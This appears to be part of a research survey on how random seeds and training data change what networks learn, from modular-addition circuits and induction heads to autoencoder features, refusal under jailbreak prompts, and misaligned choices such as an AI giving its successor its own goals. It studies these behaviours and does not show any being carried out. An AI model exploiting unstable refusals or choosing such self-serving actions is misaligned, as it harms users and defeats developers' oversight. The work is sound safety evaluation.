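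### Addition on a clock

Researchers have studied these differences most closely in small networks that learn addition on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock it is one o'clock, or 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer had learned to do such sums by rotation. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this algorithm the clock. The network places each number on a circle and adds the angles. With 12 numbers, the steps can be 30 degrees, which puts ten at 300 degrees and three at 90. The sum is 390 degrees, the same position as 30 degrees, or one o'clock.

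The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it needs a formula from trigonometry to add two of them:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

For 300 and 90 degrees this gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, which is the cosine of 30 degrees. Each possible answer c then receives a score:

score(c) = cos(30° × (a + b − c))

The correct answer, 1, has a score of 1. Its neighbour 2 has 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side of the circle, has −1.

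The clock requires multiplication, which attention can provide. When Zhong and colleagues trained a transformer with fixed attention shares, it learned another algorithm, which they call the pizza. It uses the point halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, this midpoint has the coordinates (0.25, 0.07) and lies at an angle of 15 degrees. For 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, it lies at 195 degrees, on the same line through the centre. Every answer has a line of its own, so the network only has to determine which line is closest, much like finding the slice of a pizza that contains a certain point. The scores are now

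score(c) = |cos(30° × (a − b) / 2)| × cos(30° × (a + b − c))

The new factor is the distance from the midpoint to the centre, which is 0.26 for 10 and 3 and 0.97 for 6 and 7. If the numbers are opposite each other, like 1 and 7, the distance is zero and the midpoint gives no information about the answer. Networks use several circles with different step sizes, which compensates for this. For sums modulo 59, the pizza network was right 33 percent of the time when the researchers left it one circle and 91 percent of the time when they left it three.

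The pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in this network's scores, compared with 75 percent for the clock formula. But the clock and pizza networks had different attention designs, so this comparison does not show that a new seed alone would change the algorithm. Zhong and colleagues do report that small changes to the settings or starting weights can change the algorithm, and that networks often contain several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm in parallel.

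### Reordering five cards

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, looked for a common algorithm behind a whole family of such tasks. In their main example, a network receives two ways of reordering five cards and must name the single reordering that has the same effect as doing both. There are 120 possible reorderings. It is possible to assign a matrix to each so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined reordering. With ρ(a) for the matrix of reordering a, the network's score for a candidate c is

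score(c) = trace of ρ(a) × ρ(b) × ρ(c)⁻¹

The trace is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal, and it is highest for the correct answer. For numbers on a clock, the matrices are rotations and the score is twice that of the clock algorithm, so the clock algorithm is a special case.

A network can use any of several sets of matrices. The simplest set assigns +1 to a reordering that takes an even number of swaps and −1 to one that takes an odd number. This sign only narrows the answer down to 60 of the 120 possibilities, while matrices of four by four or larger can identify it exactly. When Chughtai and colleagues trained networks with 50 seeds, most learned the sign and one particular set of four-by-four matrices, but some learned other sets, and the number of sets varied too. Some networks learned five-by-five matrices even though the simpler four-by-four ones would have been enough. They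 call this weak universality, meaning that the runs share a family of circuits but each run uses a somewhat arbitrary selection from it.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with the same architecture and found a different algorithm. In their account, each neuron helps to test one fact about the combined reordering, such as whether it moves the card in place 5 to place 1. The values −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 stand for the five places. The neuron takes the value of the place where the first reordering puts the card from place 5, and subtracts the value of the place from which the second reordering moves a card to place 1. The result is zero exactly when these are the same place, which means that the card goes from 5 to 1. Because the network replaces negative numbers with zero, it needs a second neuron with the signs reversed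 to complete the test. Twenty-five tests, one for each pair of starting and ending places, identify the reordering. The set of reorderings that pass a given test is called a coset.

The two groups of researchers studied the same kind of network, so they disagree about how to interpret it, not about how networks differ across seeds. Stander and colleagues concluded that it is very hard to be confident in an interpretation even in such a simple setting.

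### One strategy behind the variants

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of a single strategy, which also fits the coset circuits. The strategy resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, a method for identifying a number from its remainders. To add 10 and 3 modulo 12, for example, one can divide the sum by 3 and by 4 separately, which leaves a remainder of 1 both times. The numbers below 12 that leave a remainder of 1 are 1, 4, 7 and 10 when divided by 3, and 1, 5 and 9 when divided by 4, so the answer is 1, the only number on both lists.

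These lists are cosets as well. A prime number such as 59 has no factors to provide them, but a neuron can still respond to numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles. Each circle narrows down the answer, and several together give one answer a clearly higher score than the rest. McCracken and colleagues prove, for idealized neurons, that a random choice of circles works and that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Five circles are enough for sums modulo 59, and 11 for sums modulo 59,000, to give the correct answer a 90 percent chance of leading by a tenth of the maximum score. The number of circles in their trained networks also grew roughly logarithmically. They hypothesize, but do not show, that the strategy extends to other groups, such as card reorderings.

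Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, predicted part of the result before training. Their networks memorized the training examples of the card task within 390 steps but typically took about 64,000 steps to generalize, with a range of 27,600 to 160,500 across seeds. The researchers calculated from the task alone which 16-dimensional part of the 120-dimensional embedding space a network would need. Confining the embeddings to this part from the start reduced the typical time to generalize to 150 steps. When they confined the embeddings to a part that cannot distinguish all the reorderings, accuracy stopped at a limit they had calculated in advance. For example, with only the sign available, 60 reorderings look alike, so at most one answer in 60 can be right.

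In these experiments, chance strongly affected how long training took but had little effect on the final result. The theory leaves open only which of two 16-dimensional parts a run will use. It may understate the variation between runs, because some of Chughtai and colleagues' networks also learned five-by-five matrices, which belong to neither part.

Whether the runs learned "the same thing" therefore depends on the level of description:

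| Description | Comparison between networks |
|---|---|
| Answers | The same once training succeeds |
| Combining several partial clues | The same in the modular-addition networks that McCracken and colleagues studied |
| Clock or pizza | Depends largely on the attention design |
| Particular circles or matrices | Differ between seeds |

A vaguer description fits more networks, so a claim of universality is informative only if some possible network would contradict it. For example, a network that needed ten times as many circles for a modulus ten times as large would contradict the strategy proposed by McCracken and colleagues.

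### Induction heads

Researchers have not worked out the whole computation of a large language model in this way, but they have found some circuits that recur. The best known is the induction circuit, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose a story mentions "Ada Okafor" and later "Ada" again. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it, so the position of "Okafor" contains the information that "Ada" came before. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Ada" has a query that matches this information, so it attends to "Okafor" and makes that the likely next token.

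Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared four seeds of a small transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each. All four had an induction circuit, but in different heads:

| Seed | Previous-token heads (layer 1) | Induction heads (layer 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 4 | 6 and 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 and 3 | 1 and 3 |

Head numbers are arbitrary labels, so it doesn't matter that the circuit uses head 6 in one run and head 0 in another. The runs do differ in how many heads the circuit uses. In every run, the previous-token head is in an earlier layer than the induction head, because the induction head relies on what the previous-token head has written.

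To compare the runs as a whole, Wang and colleagues also estimated how strongly each of the 16 heads supported or opposed the prediction of each token in a large sample. They then drew a map of each run with similar tokens close together. The four maps looked very similar, with repeated patterns and word endings in corresponding places. Some of this resemblance may have a simple cause, because 95 percent of the variation in the first run lay along one direction, which reflected whether the heads on average supported or opposed a token. A cluster of spaces and line breaks split off from the other tokens during training in only two of the four runs.

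A component can form at a similar time across training runs but in different layers. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked previous-token heads in nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia. The heads generally emerged around step 1,000 of 143,000, somewhat earlier in larger models. A single curve of previous-token attention over training steps explained 95 percent of the variation across all seeds and sizes. But in the smallest models, the heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others. Trott measured only where the heads attended, which does not establish how the models used them.

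Individual neurons, the units in the step after attention, match far less often. Gurnee and colleagues ran 100 million tokens through five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds and looked for pairs of neurons across models that responded to the same inputs. Only about 1 percent of neurons in the medium-sized model and 4 percent in the small one had close counterparts in the others. The cutoff for a close match is somewhat arbitrary, but the researchers compared every possible pair, so differences in how the neurons are numbered can't explain the low match rate. The neurons that did match usually had a clear function. For example, one responded when the previous token contained a comma, and another made years less likely as the next token.

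### Differences that come from the measuring tool

Two runs can also appear to differ because the method of examining them is unreliable. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies two methods to the same model and task, both estimating how much each part of the network contributes to an answer. It reports an overlap of 0.23 between the resulting circuits, where 1 means identical circuits and 0 means no shared parts. If each circuit had 100 parts, they would share about 37. One of the methods, used alone on two different tasks, produced more similar circuits, with an overlap of 0.56.

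The choice of test sentences can also affect which circuit researchers find. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) covers 136 pairs of variants of the same task, and a circuit found on one variant often failed to explain the same model's behaviour on the other. Researchers who compare circuits between runs therefore need to use the same method and sentences, and to measure how much their results vary within a single run.

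Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal state as a combination of a few directions from a long list. Researchers treat these directions as the model's features and try to work out what each one means. Some hoped to get a complete list of features, which they could search for ones related to lying, for example.

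Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They counted two features as shared only if their directions were similar both where the autoencoder reads the model's internal state and where it reconstructs that state. On Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared only 30 percent of their features. On the smaller Pythia 160M, two with 32,000 features each shared 42 percent. Both autoencoders in a pair were trained on the same model, so the differences came from the autoencoders, not the model.

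Many of the unshared features had clear meanings, so they were not just noise. Even among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M, about 35 percent of each one's features appeared in none of the others. The overlap rose with longer training and fell when the autoencoders had more features. An older type of autoencoder was more consistent than the type Paulo and Belrose mainly used.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied the features that do not reappear. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in another autoencoder about 75 percent of the time, but one group of features reappeared nearly always and a smaller group almost never did. The 75 percent figure is higher than Paulo and Belrose's, but the two are not directly comparable because the model was different, the lists were shorter,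 and the matching rule was based only on the direction used for reconstruction.

Removing the unstable features affected the model's predictions less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their being active less often. The unstable features usually responded to surface details such as fragments of words, whereas stable features more often corresponded to phrases and grammatical roles.

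Although the individual directions changed from seed to seed, together they covered much the same part of the model's internal space. For example, one autoencoder might describe the space inside a cube with the three edges that meet at a corner, while another might use the cube's diagonal and two further directions. Both sets cover all three dimensions, but the cosine of the angle between the diagonal and any edge is only 0.58. Both studies required a cosine of at least 0.7 to match two features, so the diagonal would count as a feature without a counterpart.

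### Features that match after a rotation

Two separately trained models can differ in the same way as two autoencoders. Suppose a layer multiplies an internal state h by its weights W. If another model's state is the same except for a rotation R, its weights can undo that rotation:

(W × R⁻¹) × (R × h) = W × h

Both layers give the same result, so the training loss does little to determine which orientation a model learns. A direction that represents "French" in one model may represent something else, or nothing, in the other.

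*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested this on nine seeds of Pythia 70M. An autoencoder trained on one seed reconstructed another seed's internal states less accurately than always returning their average would have. McCann then ran both models on the same batch of text and found the single rotation that best aligned their states. After this rotation, the autoencoder worked almost as well on the second model as on the first. The rotations were large and statistically indistinguishable from random ones. McCann found the same effect between different stages of a single training run.

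If this is correct, models trained from different seeds represent mostly the same information in different coordinates. The finding needs independent replication. Puzzlingly, 98 percent of the features already appeared to match before any rotation, by the usual comparison of reconstruction directions, even though a random rotation in 512 dimensions should leave almost every direction nearly perpendicular to where it started. The largest models tested so far are also tiny by current standards.

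Rotation does not explain why so few neurons match. The state that layers pass to one another can be rotated freely, but the neurons' inputs cannot, because each neuron applies its function to a single number and a rotation would mix these numbers. Runs can therefore represent the same information but distribute the computation differently across their neurons.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

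Rotation is a strict test of whether two models arrange their states in the same way. It preserves all distances and angles, so it cannot align arrangements that differ. More flexible transformations can make different arrangements appear to match.

This is a problem for a common way of testing whether a network uses a particular algorithm. Researchers choose a map that translates the network's internal state into the algorithm's variables. They then replace one variable with its value from a different input, translate the result back into an internal state and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's output would. For the clock, they might replace the angle for 3 with the angle for 5 and check whether the answer to 10 + 3 changes from 1 to 3.

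Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any function, almost any network passes this test for any algorithm. Their main assumption is injectivity, meaning that different inputs produce different states, which holds for language models with probability 1. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore work out the input from the state and carry out the algorithm itself, so passing the test doesn't show that the network runs the algorithm.

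An experiment confirmed this with a task in which a model reads a sentence such as "Ana and Tom met, and Tom gave a book to" and has to continue with "Ana". Untrained language models with random weights passed the test perfectly. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough to pass, so the complexity of the map needed is informative even when passing the test is not.

Most researchers use only linear maps, which avoids this result but assumes that networks encode information linearly, and there is evidence that they do not always. A sensible check is to apply the same procedure, with the same kind of map, to an untrained network. If the untrained network also seems to share the algorithm found in two trained runs, the agreement between those runs is not evidence of universality. The same check is useful for autoencoders, because those trained on random networks have also produced features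 with plausible explanations, according to work cited by Gerasimov and colleagues.

### Applying a finding to another run

A finding about what a circuit does is more likely to apply to another run than a finding about where it is. If researchers find an induction circuit in one language model, they can reasonably expect a new run of the same training recipe to have one, but they will have to locate the heads again. Trott suggests that induction heads recur partly because continuing earlier patterns helps so directly with next-token prediction. A circuit that affects only rare inputs has less influence on the loss, so there is less reason to expect it in every run.

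Four or nine seeds are also too few to establish that nearly every run has a certain circuit. The evidence is stronger for induction heads because researchers have found them in many different models.

Assuming that a direction carries over between training runs is riskier than assuming that a circuit's function does. A probe trained to recognize requests for attack code from one model's internal state may perform no better than chance on a separately trained model. A developer could try to match the two models' internal states with a rotation, or simply train a new probe, but would have to test either on labelled requests. Models fine-tuned from the same base model are an easier case because they start with the same coordinates, and researchers have found directions that several misaligned fine-tunes share.

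Failing to find a feature is the weakest evidence. If an autoencoder trained on a model contains no feature for deceiving the user, another autoencoder trained on the same model may still contain one. Even if the model has no such feature, a model trained with a different seed might.

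## Refusal behaviour across training runs

Developers teach refusal mainly in post-training, using examples of harmful requests and suitable refusals. If they pretrained a second base model on the same data and gave it the same post-training, it would presumably learn to refuse too, but it might not refuse the same requests. To test this, researchers have to separate differences between the two models from the variation in a single model's answers to the same request.

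### Repeated answers from one model

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four open models with 7 billion to 12 billion weights on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of requests received more than one label.

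A request can count as unstable in this sense even if the model almost always refuses it. If a model refuses a request 95 percent of the time, there is a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95^20) that at least one of 20 answers won't be a refusal. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models, a single answer matched the most common label among all 20 for 92.5 percent of requests. Much of the instability also involved partial answers. When Larsen counted these as refusals, the average share of unstable requests fell from 24.9 to 11.4 percent.

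Even at temperature zero, 5 to 12 percent of requests received more than one label. Rounding differences probably explain part of this, since Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer all five times to only 154 of the 876 requests. The judge also gave different labels to identical answers for 9 of those 154 requests.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) points out that many safety benchmarks assume one answer represents how a model behaves. More sampling corrects this error. If a model refuses a request half the time, an estimate from 20 answers has a standard error of 11 percentage points, and 2,000 answers reduce it to about 1. But no number of answers from one model can show how a model from another training run would behave.

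### A study of 150 models

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared models from many training runs. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The researchers started from models released with *DataDecide* (2025), a study of how to choose pretraining data using small experiments. These included models with a billion weights for each of 25 data recipes, pretrained on 100 billion tokens with three different seeds. The pretraining seed determined both the starting weights and the order of the data.

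Chang and colleagues gave all 75 base models the same post-training, which consisted of instruction tuning that included safety examples, followed by direct preference optimization (DPO). They did this twice for each base model, with two post-training seeds that changed only the order of the examples:

25 data recipes × 3 pretraining seeds × 2 post-training seeds = 150 models

Each model then answered 3,212 adversarial prompts 20 times each, which produced about 9.6 million answers. A judge model called WildGuard classified each answer as a refusal or not. A model's failure rate on a prompt was the share of its coherent answers that were not refusals.

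The study compared two models by calculating the correlation between their failure rates across the prompts. The correlation is 1 if the rates rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relation. It measures whether the models tend to fail on the same prompts and ignores how often they fail overall. If one model fails exactly 10 percentage points more often than the other on every prompt, their correlation is still 1.

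Random variation between answers lowers the correlation, even for two identical models. The researchers corrected for this with a method that Charles Spearman published in 1904. They first calculated each model's reliability ρ by splitting its 20 answers into two halves and correlating the failure rates from each half. With h for that correlation, the reliability of the full set of 20 is

ρ = 2h / (1 + h)

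For models a and b with an observed correlation of r, the corrected correlation is

r_corrected = r / √(ρ_a × ρ_b)

For example, if the halves correlate at 0.895 in both models, each has a reliability of about 0.945. An observed correlation of 0.930 then becomes 0.984.

The researchers could check this correction when they repeated the post-training of twelve models with the same base models and seeds, changing only how the work was divided among GPUs. The correlation between the repeated models and the originals was 0.945 before the correction and 0.9999 after it, so by this measure the two versions behaved almost identically.

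### Which prompts a model fails on

The average results for the 150 models were:

| What two models share | Corrected correlation | Chance that a prompt one model reliably fails on is also one for the other |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Data recipe, but not the pretraining run | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

"Reliably" here means a failure rate of at least 90 percent. Even models with the same base model agree only 75 percent of the time by this standard, partly because a prompt with a true failure rate near 90 percent can be measured above or below that threshold by chance.

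Using a different pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data recipe as well lowered it by a further 0.032. In all 25 data recipes, models that shared a base model agreed more than models from separate runs. Chang and colleagues could identify a model's pretraining run from the prompts on which it failed. They took one model from each of the 75 runs and looked for the most similar model among those with the other post-training seed. They found the right run every time, and 98 percent of the time when they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts. They identified the data recipe of a model from an unfamiliar run in 24 of 50 cases.

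The correlation of 0.811 is partly due to some prompts being harder for all the models to refuse. For 1,212 of the prompts, the researchers could estimate the average effect of each request and each type of attack, and they subtracted both. For 24 of the data recipes, the average correlation between models from different runs of the same recipe then fell to 0.42, while models with a shared base model still correlated at about 0.95.

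The ranking of attacks also changed between runs. The most effective type of attack was the same for both models in 67 percent of pairs with a shared base model, but in only 27 percent of pairs from different runs of one data recipe. When one type of attack succeeded 10 to 20 percentage points more often than another on the first model, the order was reversed on the second in 2.2 percent of cases with a shared base model and 25.3 percent with different runs.

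Weaknesses found in one model help predict weaknesses in models from other training runs. On the 10 percent of prompts where one model failed most often, a model from another run of the same data recipe failed only about 7 percent less often. A developer can therefore expect most of the worst failures to recur after retraining, but the new model may also fail in ways the old one didn't.

The small effect of the data recipe may also depend on which recipes the researchers compared. The 25 recipes were variations on five source datasets, and all the models received the same safety examples. One recipe kept only the 3 percent of documents a classifier rated most educational, and its models had an average correlation of just 0.647 with models from the other recipes. More unusual pretraining data might therefore matter about as much as a new training run.

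### Repeating a run with the same seed

The models that shared a base model also shared a pretraining seed, so the seed might explain their agreement. To test this, Chang and colleagues pretrained one base model twice more from its original seed. Both reruns started with the same weights as the original and used the data in the same order, but rounding still differed. In a separate test, runs from this seed had slightly different weights after one training step. By the end of pretraining, the reruns' weights were about 94 percent as far from the original's as those of a run with a different seed. Kwok and colleagues found the same kind of divergence in image classifiers.

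After post-training, models from different runs with this seed had an average correlation of 0.844. On the same data recipe, the correlation was 0.814 for models with different pretraining seeds and 0.985 for models that shared a base model. Repeating the seed therefore produced only about 18 percent of the extra agreement that came from sharing a base model.

The original run used different hardware and software, but this doesn't seem to explain the result. The two reruns, which the researchers did on their own machines, correlated at 0.851 with each other and at 0.839 and 0.842 with the original. In two further runs, keeping only the starting weights or only the data order the same had no detectable effect on agreement.

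Even the small benefit of repeating the seed is uncertain, because the researchers repeated only one seed, and on harmless prompts the same-seed models agreed less than models with different seeds (0.819 versus 0.851). A developer who records the seed but loses the trained weights can't count on recovering the same pattern of refusals by retraining.

### How often a model fails

The correlations don't show how often each model fails, so Chang and colleagues analysed each model's average failure rate separately. They divided the variance of this rate across the 150 models into three parts:

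| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12–70% |
| Base model within a data recipe | 32% | 16–59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11–37% |

The data recipe seems to affect how often a model fails much more than which prompts it fails on. But the intervals are wide, and the result depends on the judge model. With Qwen3Guard as the judge instead, the base model accounted for 49 percent of the variance and the data recipe for 23 percent.

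Under either judge, chance has a large effect on a model's failure rate. By WildGuard's labels, a single model's rate typically differed from the average for its data recipe by 3.44 percentage points. The averages for the 25 recipes had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so random differences within a recipe were about as large as the differences between recipes. When the researchers compared two recipes using one model from each, they got the opposite order from the recipes' six-model averages in 23.4 percent of cases.

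When a study compares two recipes using one model from each, it is more likely to rank them wrongly if their average failure rates are close. Suppose the averages are 52 and 55 percent. The difference between the two models has a standard error of √2 × 3.44, or about 4.9 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the study will rank the recipes in the wrong order about 27 percent of the time. With averages 10 points apart, the chance of a wrong ranking falls to about 2 percent. A study that tests one model per recipe can therefore detect a large effect of the data but not a difference of a few points.

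### Judge errors and the size of the models

WildGuard, the judge, often counted refusals as failures. Its labels gave the 150 models an average failure rate of 52.8 percent. Two of the researchers then labelled a sample of answers without seeing WildGuard's labels. They agreed with only about half of the failures it had reported, though it had missed very few real ones. The researchers corrected for these errors and estimated an average failure rate of 27.8 percent.

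Such errors could also exaggerate how much models with a shared base model agree. These models often write nearly identical answers, so the judge may make the same mistake on each. To check this, the same two researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models, two built on each of two base models. By their labels, the correlation between models with a shared base model was 0.156 higher than between models from different runs. WildGuard's labels for the same answers gave a difference of 0.203. These figures are not corrected for sampling noise, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.173 for the full study.

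The 95 percent interval for the human result runs from 0.036 to 0.294, which supports a real effect in these four models but leaves its size uncertain. The two researchers disagreed on 332 of the labels and usually settled on the choice of the one who had registered the study's prediction. But each researcher's original labels also gave a positive difference (0.144 and 0.124).

The largest models had only a billion weights, far fewer than current commercial models. Chang and colleagues repeated part of the study with smaller models and found that sharing a base model raised the correlation by 0.204 at 150 million weights and 0.211 at 300 million, compared with 0.171 at a billion for the same data recipe. The smaller models failed on most prompts, which can itself affect the correlations, so these figures don't show that the effect shrinks with size. Refusals might be more consistent across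 runs in larger models, as next-token predictions are in the Pythia family, but nobody has yet tested this with repeated pretraining.

All 150 models also used the same post-training method. Replacing the safety examples with other public data left the result almost unchanged for one data recipe (0.178 compared with 0.175). But the post-training did not include reinforcement learning, and a new post-training seed changed only the order of the examples, which is a mild test. A different method could change a model's refusals much more than a new seed did.

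### Refusal after further training

Later training can weaken refusal, even if the training data contains nothing harmful. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two open models on ordinary instructions, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning substantially increased the share of requests the models fulfilled in every combination, but the share varied by seed. In the most extreme case, it was 73 percent with one seed and 82 percent with another. Random sampling of the answers contributed to this spread, since repeated tests of one fixed model also gave different scores.

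Two models that refuse equally often can also respond differently to the same further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of OLMo-2-1B, an open model, after it had been trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a different source, such as web pages, mathematics or safety text. The safety text described harmful situations and included unsafe draft replies with critiques or revisions. They then gave all six copies the same instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning), which included examples of refusal.

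After this stage, the web version refused 89.5 percent of harmful requests and the safety version 88.2 percent, so they would have seemed about equally safe in a test at this point. The researchers then applied DPO, using preferences for helpful answers. The web version's refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points and the safety version's by 24.0. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task had a similar effect. Both versions learned the task about equally well, but the web version's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety version's by 6.1.

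The order of the data also mattered. In another experiment, two copies of a model trained on the same web and safety text in opposite orders. Under DPO, refusal fell by an average of 21 points in the copy that received the safety text last and 36 points in the copy that received it first. Safety text also reduced the loss in a Pythia model, which lost 10.5 points with safety text and 25.3 with web text.

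Lu and colleagues detected refusals by searching for typical phrases such as "I cannot". When they checked the labels with WildGuard, 97 to 99 percent matched, and the difference between the versions was confirmed. But the safety version of OLMo also refused more harmless requests, so it had kept a general tendency to refuse rather than a better ability to recognize harm.

The benefit also shrank when the same 500 million tokens made up a smaller part of pretraining. It was 9.1 points after 49 billion earlier tokens, 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. A small amount of safety text at the end of a long pretraining run may therefore have little effect.

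The experiment shows that a refusal test halfway through post-training can miss a difference that appears later, so a developer who plans further training, even on arithmetic, needs to test refusal again afterwards. The six copies differed because the researchers gave them different data, so the experiment doesn't show how much refusal would vary between seeds.

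## Values and misalignment across training runs

Refusal is only one of a model's dispositions. Developers also want to know whether a model is honest, whether it would resist being replaced, and whether another training run would produce a model that behaves the same way. A model's values, in the sense used here, are its consistent preferences among answers or actions. Researchers have several ways to measure them, and each leaves something out:

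| Measure | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Word rankings | Researchers score many single words as answers to a question such as what the greatest thing is | Anything that takes more than a word to express |
| Reward scores | A model trained on human preferences scores whole answers | How an assistant trained on those scores would behave |
| Choices | The model picks one of two described actions | What it would do if nobody listed the options |
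| Judged answers | A second model grades freely written answers | Which kind of bad behaviour occurred, unless the judge looks for each kind separately |

Some studies of values repeat fine-tuning or pretraining with new seeds, while others change the pretraining data or compare families of models. Model families differ in architecture, data and much else, so a difference in values between two families doesn't show how a new seed would affect a model's values.

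### Model family

A reward model is a language model that developers retrain to score answers by how much people would like them. Developers then use these scores to train an assistant through reinforcement learning. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked whether reward models inherit preferences from the language models they were trained from.

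Researchers compared ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama, using 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used a word list from psychology to sort possible answers into agency (such as "freedom" and "success") and communion (such as "love" and "family"). Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma reward models did, and ranked communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. Even the Llama models' ten top-scoring words included more communion words than agency words on average (3.7 against 2.3), compared with 5 and 0 for Gemma models.

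The researchers found the same difference in the word probabilities of the instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, and in the pretrained models before any post-training. To compare whole vocabularies, they used the formula for the optimum of reward training in reverse. If that training multiplies each probability by an exponential of the reward, the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities acts as a reward that would turn one model into the other. A plain ratio gives too much importance to words that neither model would use, so they weighted it by the average probability. With p for Gemma's probability and q for Llama's:

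score = ½(p + q) × log(q/p)

If Gemma gives a word a probability of 0.05 and Llama gives it 0.40, the word's score is 0.47. A word with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million has a larger ratio, but its score is only about 0.000003. In the real comparison of two small models, "Freedom" had the highest score of any token, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families.

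Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on both base models with identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then levelled off without closing. Across datasets of different sizes, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to mitigate the gap. Reward models built on Qwen, a third model family, still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models, trained with a method that preserves more of the base model, still had a large gap after more than 630,000.

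All these runs used fixed seeds, so they don't show how much chance contributes. The difference appears across many sizes and versions of each family, so it is unlikely to result from chance in a single run. But models within a family may share data or be trained on one another's outputs, so they are not independent runs of the same training procedure.

### Pretraining data

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models that had the same architecture but were pretrained on text that differed in what it contained about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two had synthetic documents added to their training text, making up about 1 percent of the total. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving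 badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well.

The test described a situation and offered two actions. In one example, the model is designing its successor and can give it either the developers' goals or its own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers withheld another 1,503 to test whether the effect generalized. Before post-training, the models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

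| Pretraining text | Situations covered by the documents | Withheld situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then received the same instruction tuning and preference training. In the covered situations, with a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, and the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose it 9 percent of the time. The model trained with added stories of bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one, so the ranking of the base models did not fully predict the ranking of the assistants.

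The error bars in this study cover eight prompt formats, not repeated training runs. In the refusal study of 150 models, the difference between two single models had a standard error of about 4.9 percentage points, which gives a rough idea of how much chance could matter. If seeds mattered equally here, the 25-point gap after post-training would be about five standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. The increase from 45 to 51 percent would be only slightly more than one standard error, so it could easily come from the seed.

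The test also measures what a model predicts an AI assistant would choose, which may differ from what the model does when it has tools and a long task. But the result is good evidence that the same post-training can produce assistants with different tendencies when the pretraining data differs.

### Pretraining seed

The best direct evidence about pretraining seeds comes from small reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) pretrained a T5 language model with five seeds, which determined the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each resulting model with five more seeds. This gave 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion weights.

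Most of the reward models learned from human preference pairs. With r for the reward and σ for the S-shaped function used earlier for capabilities, the model's probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

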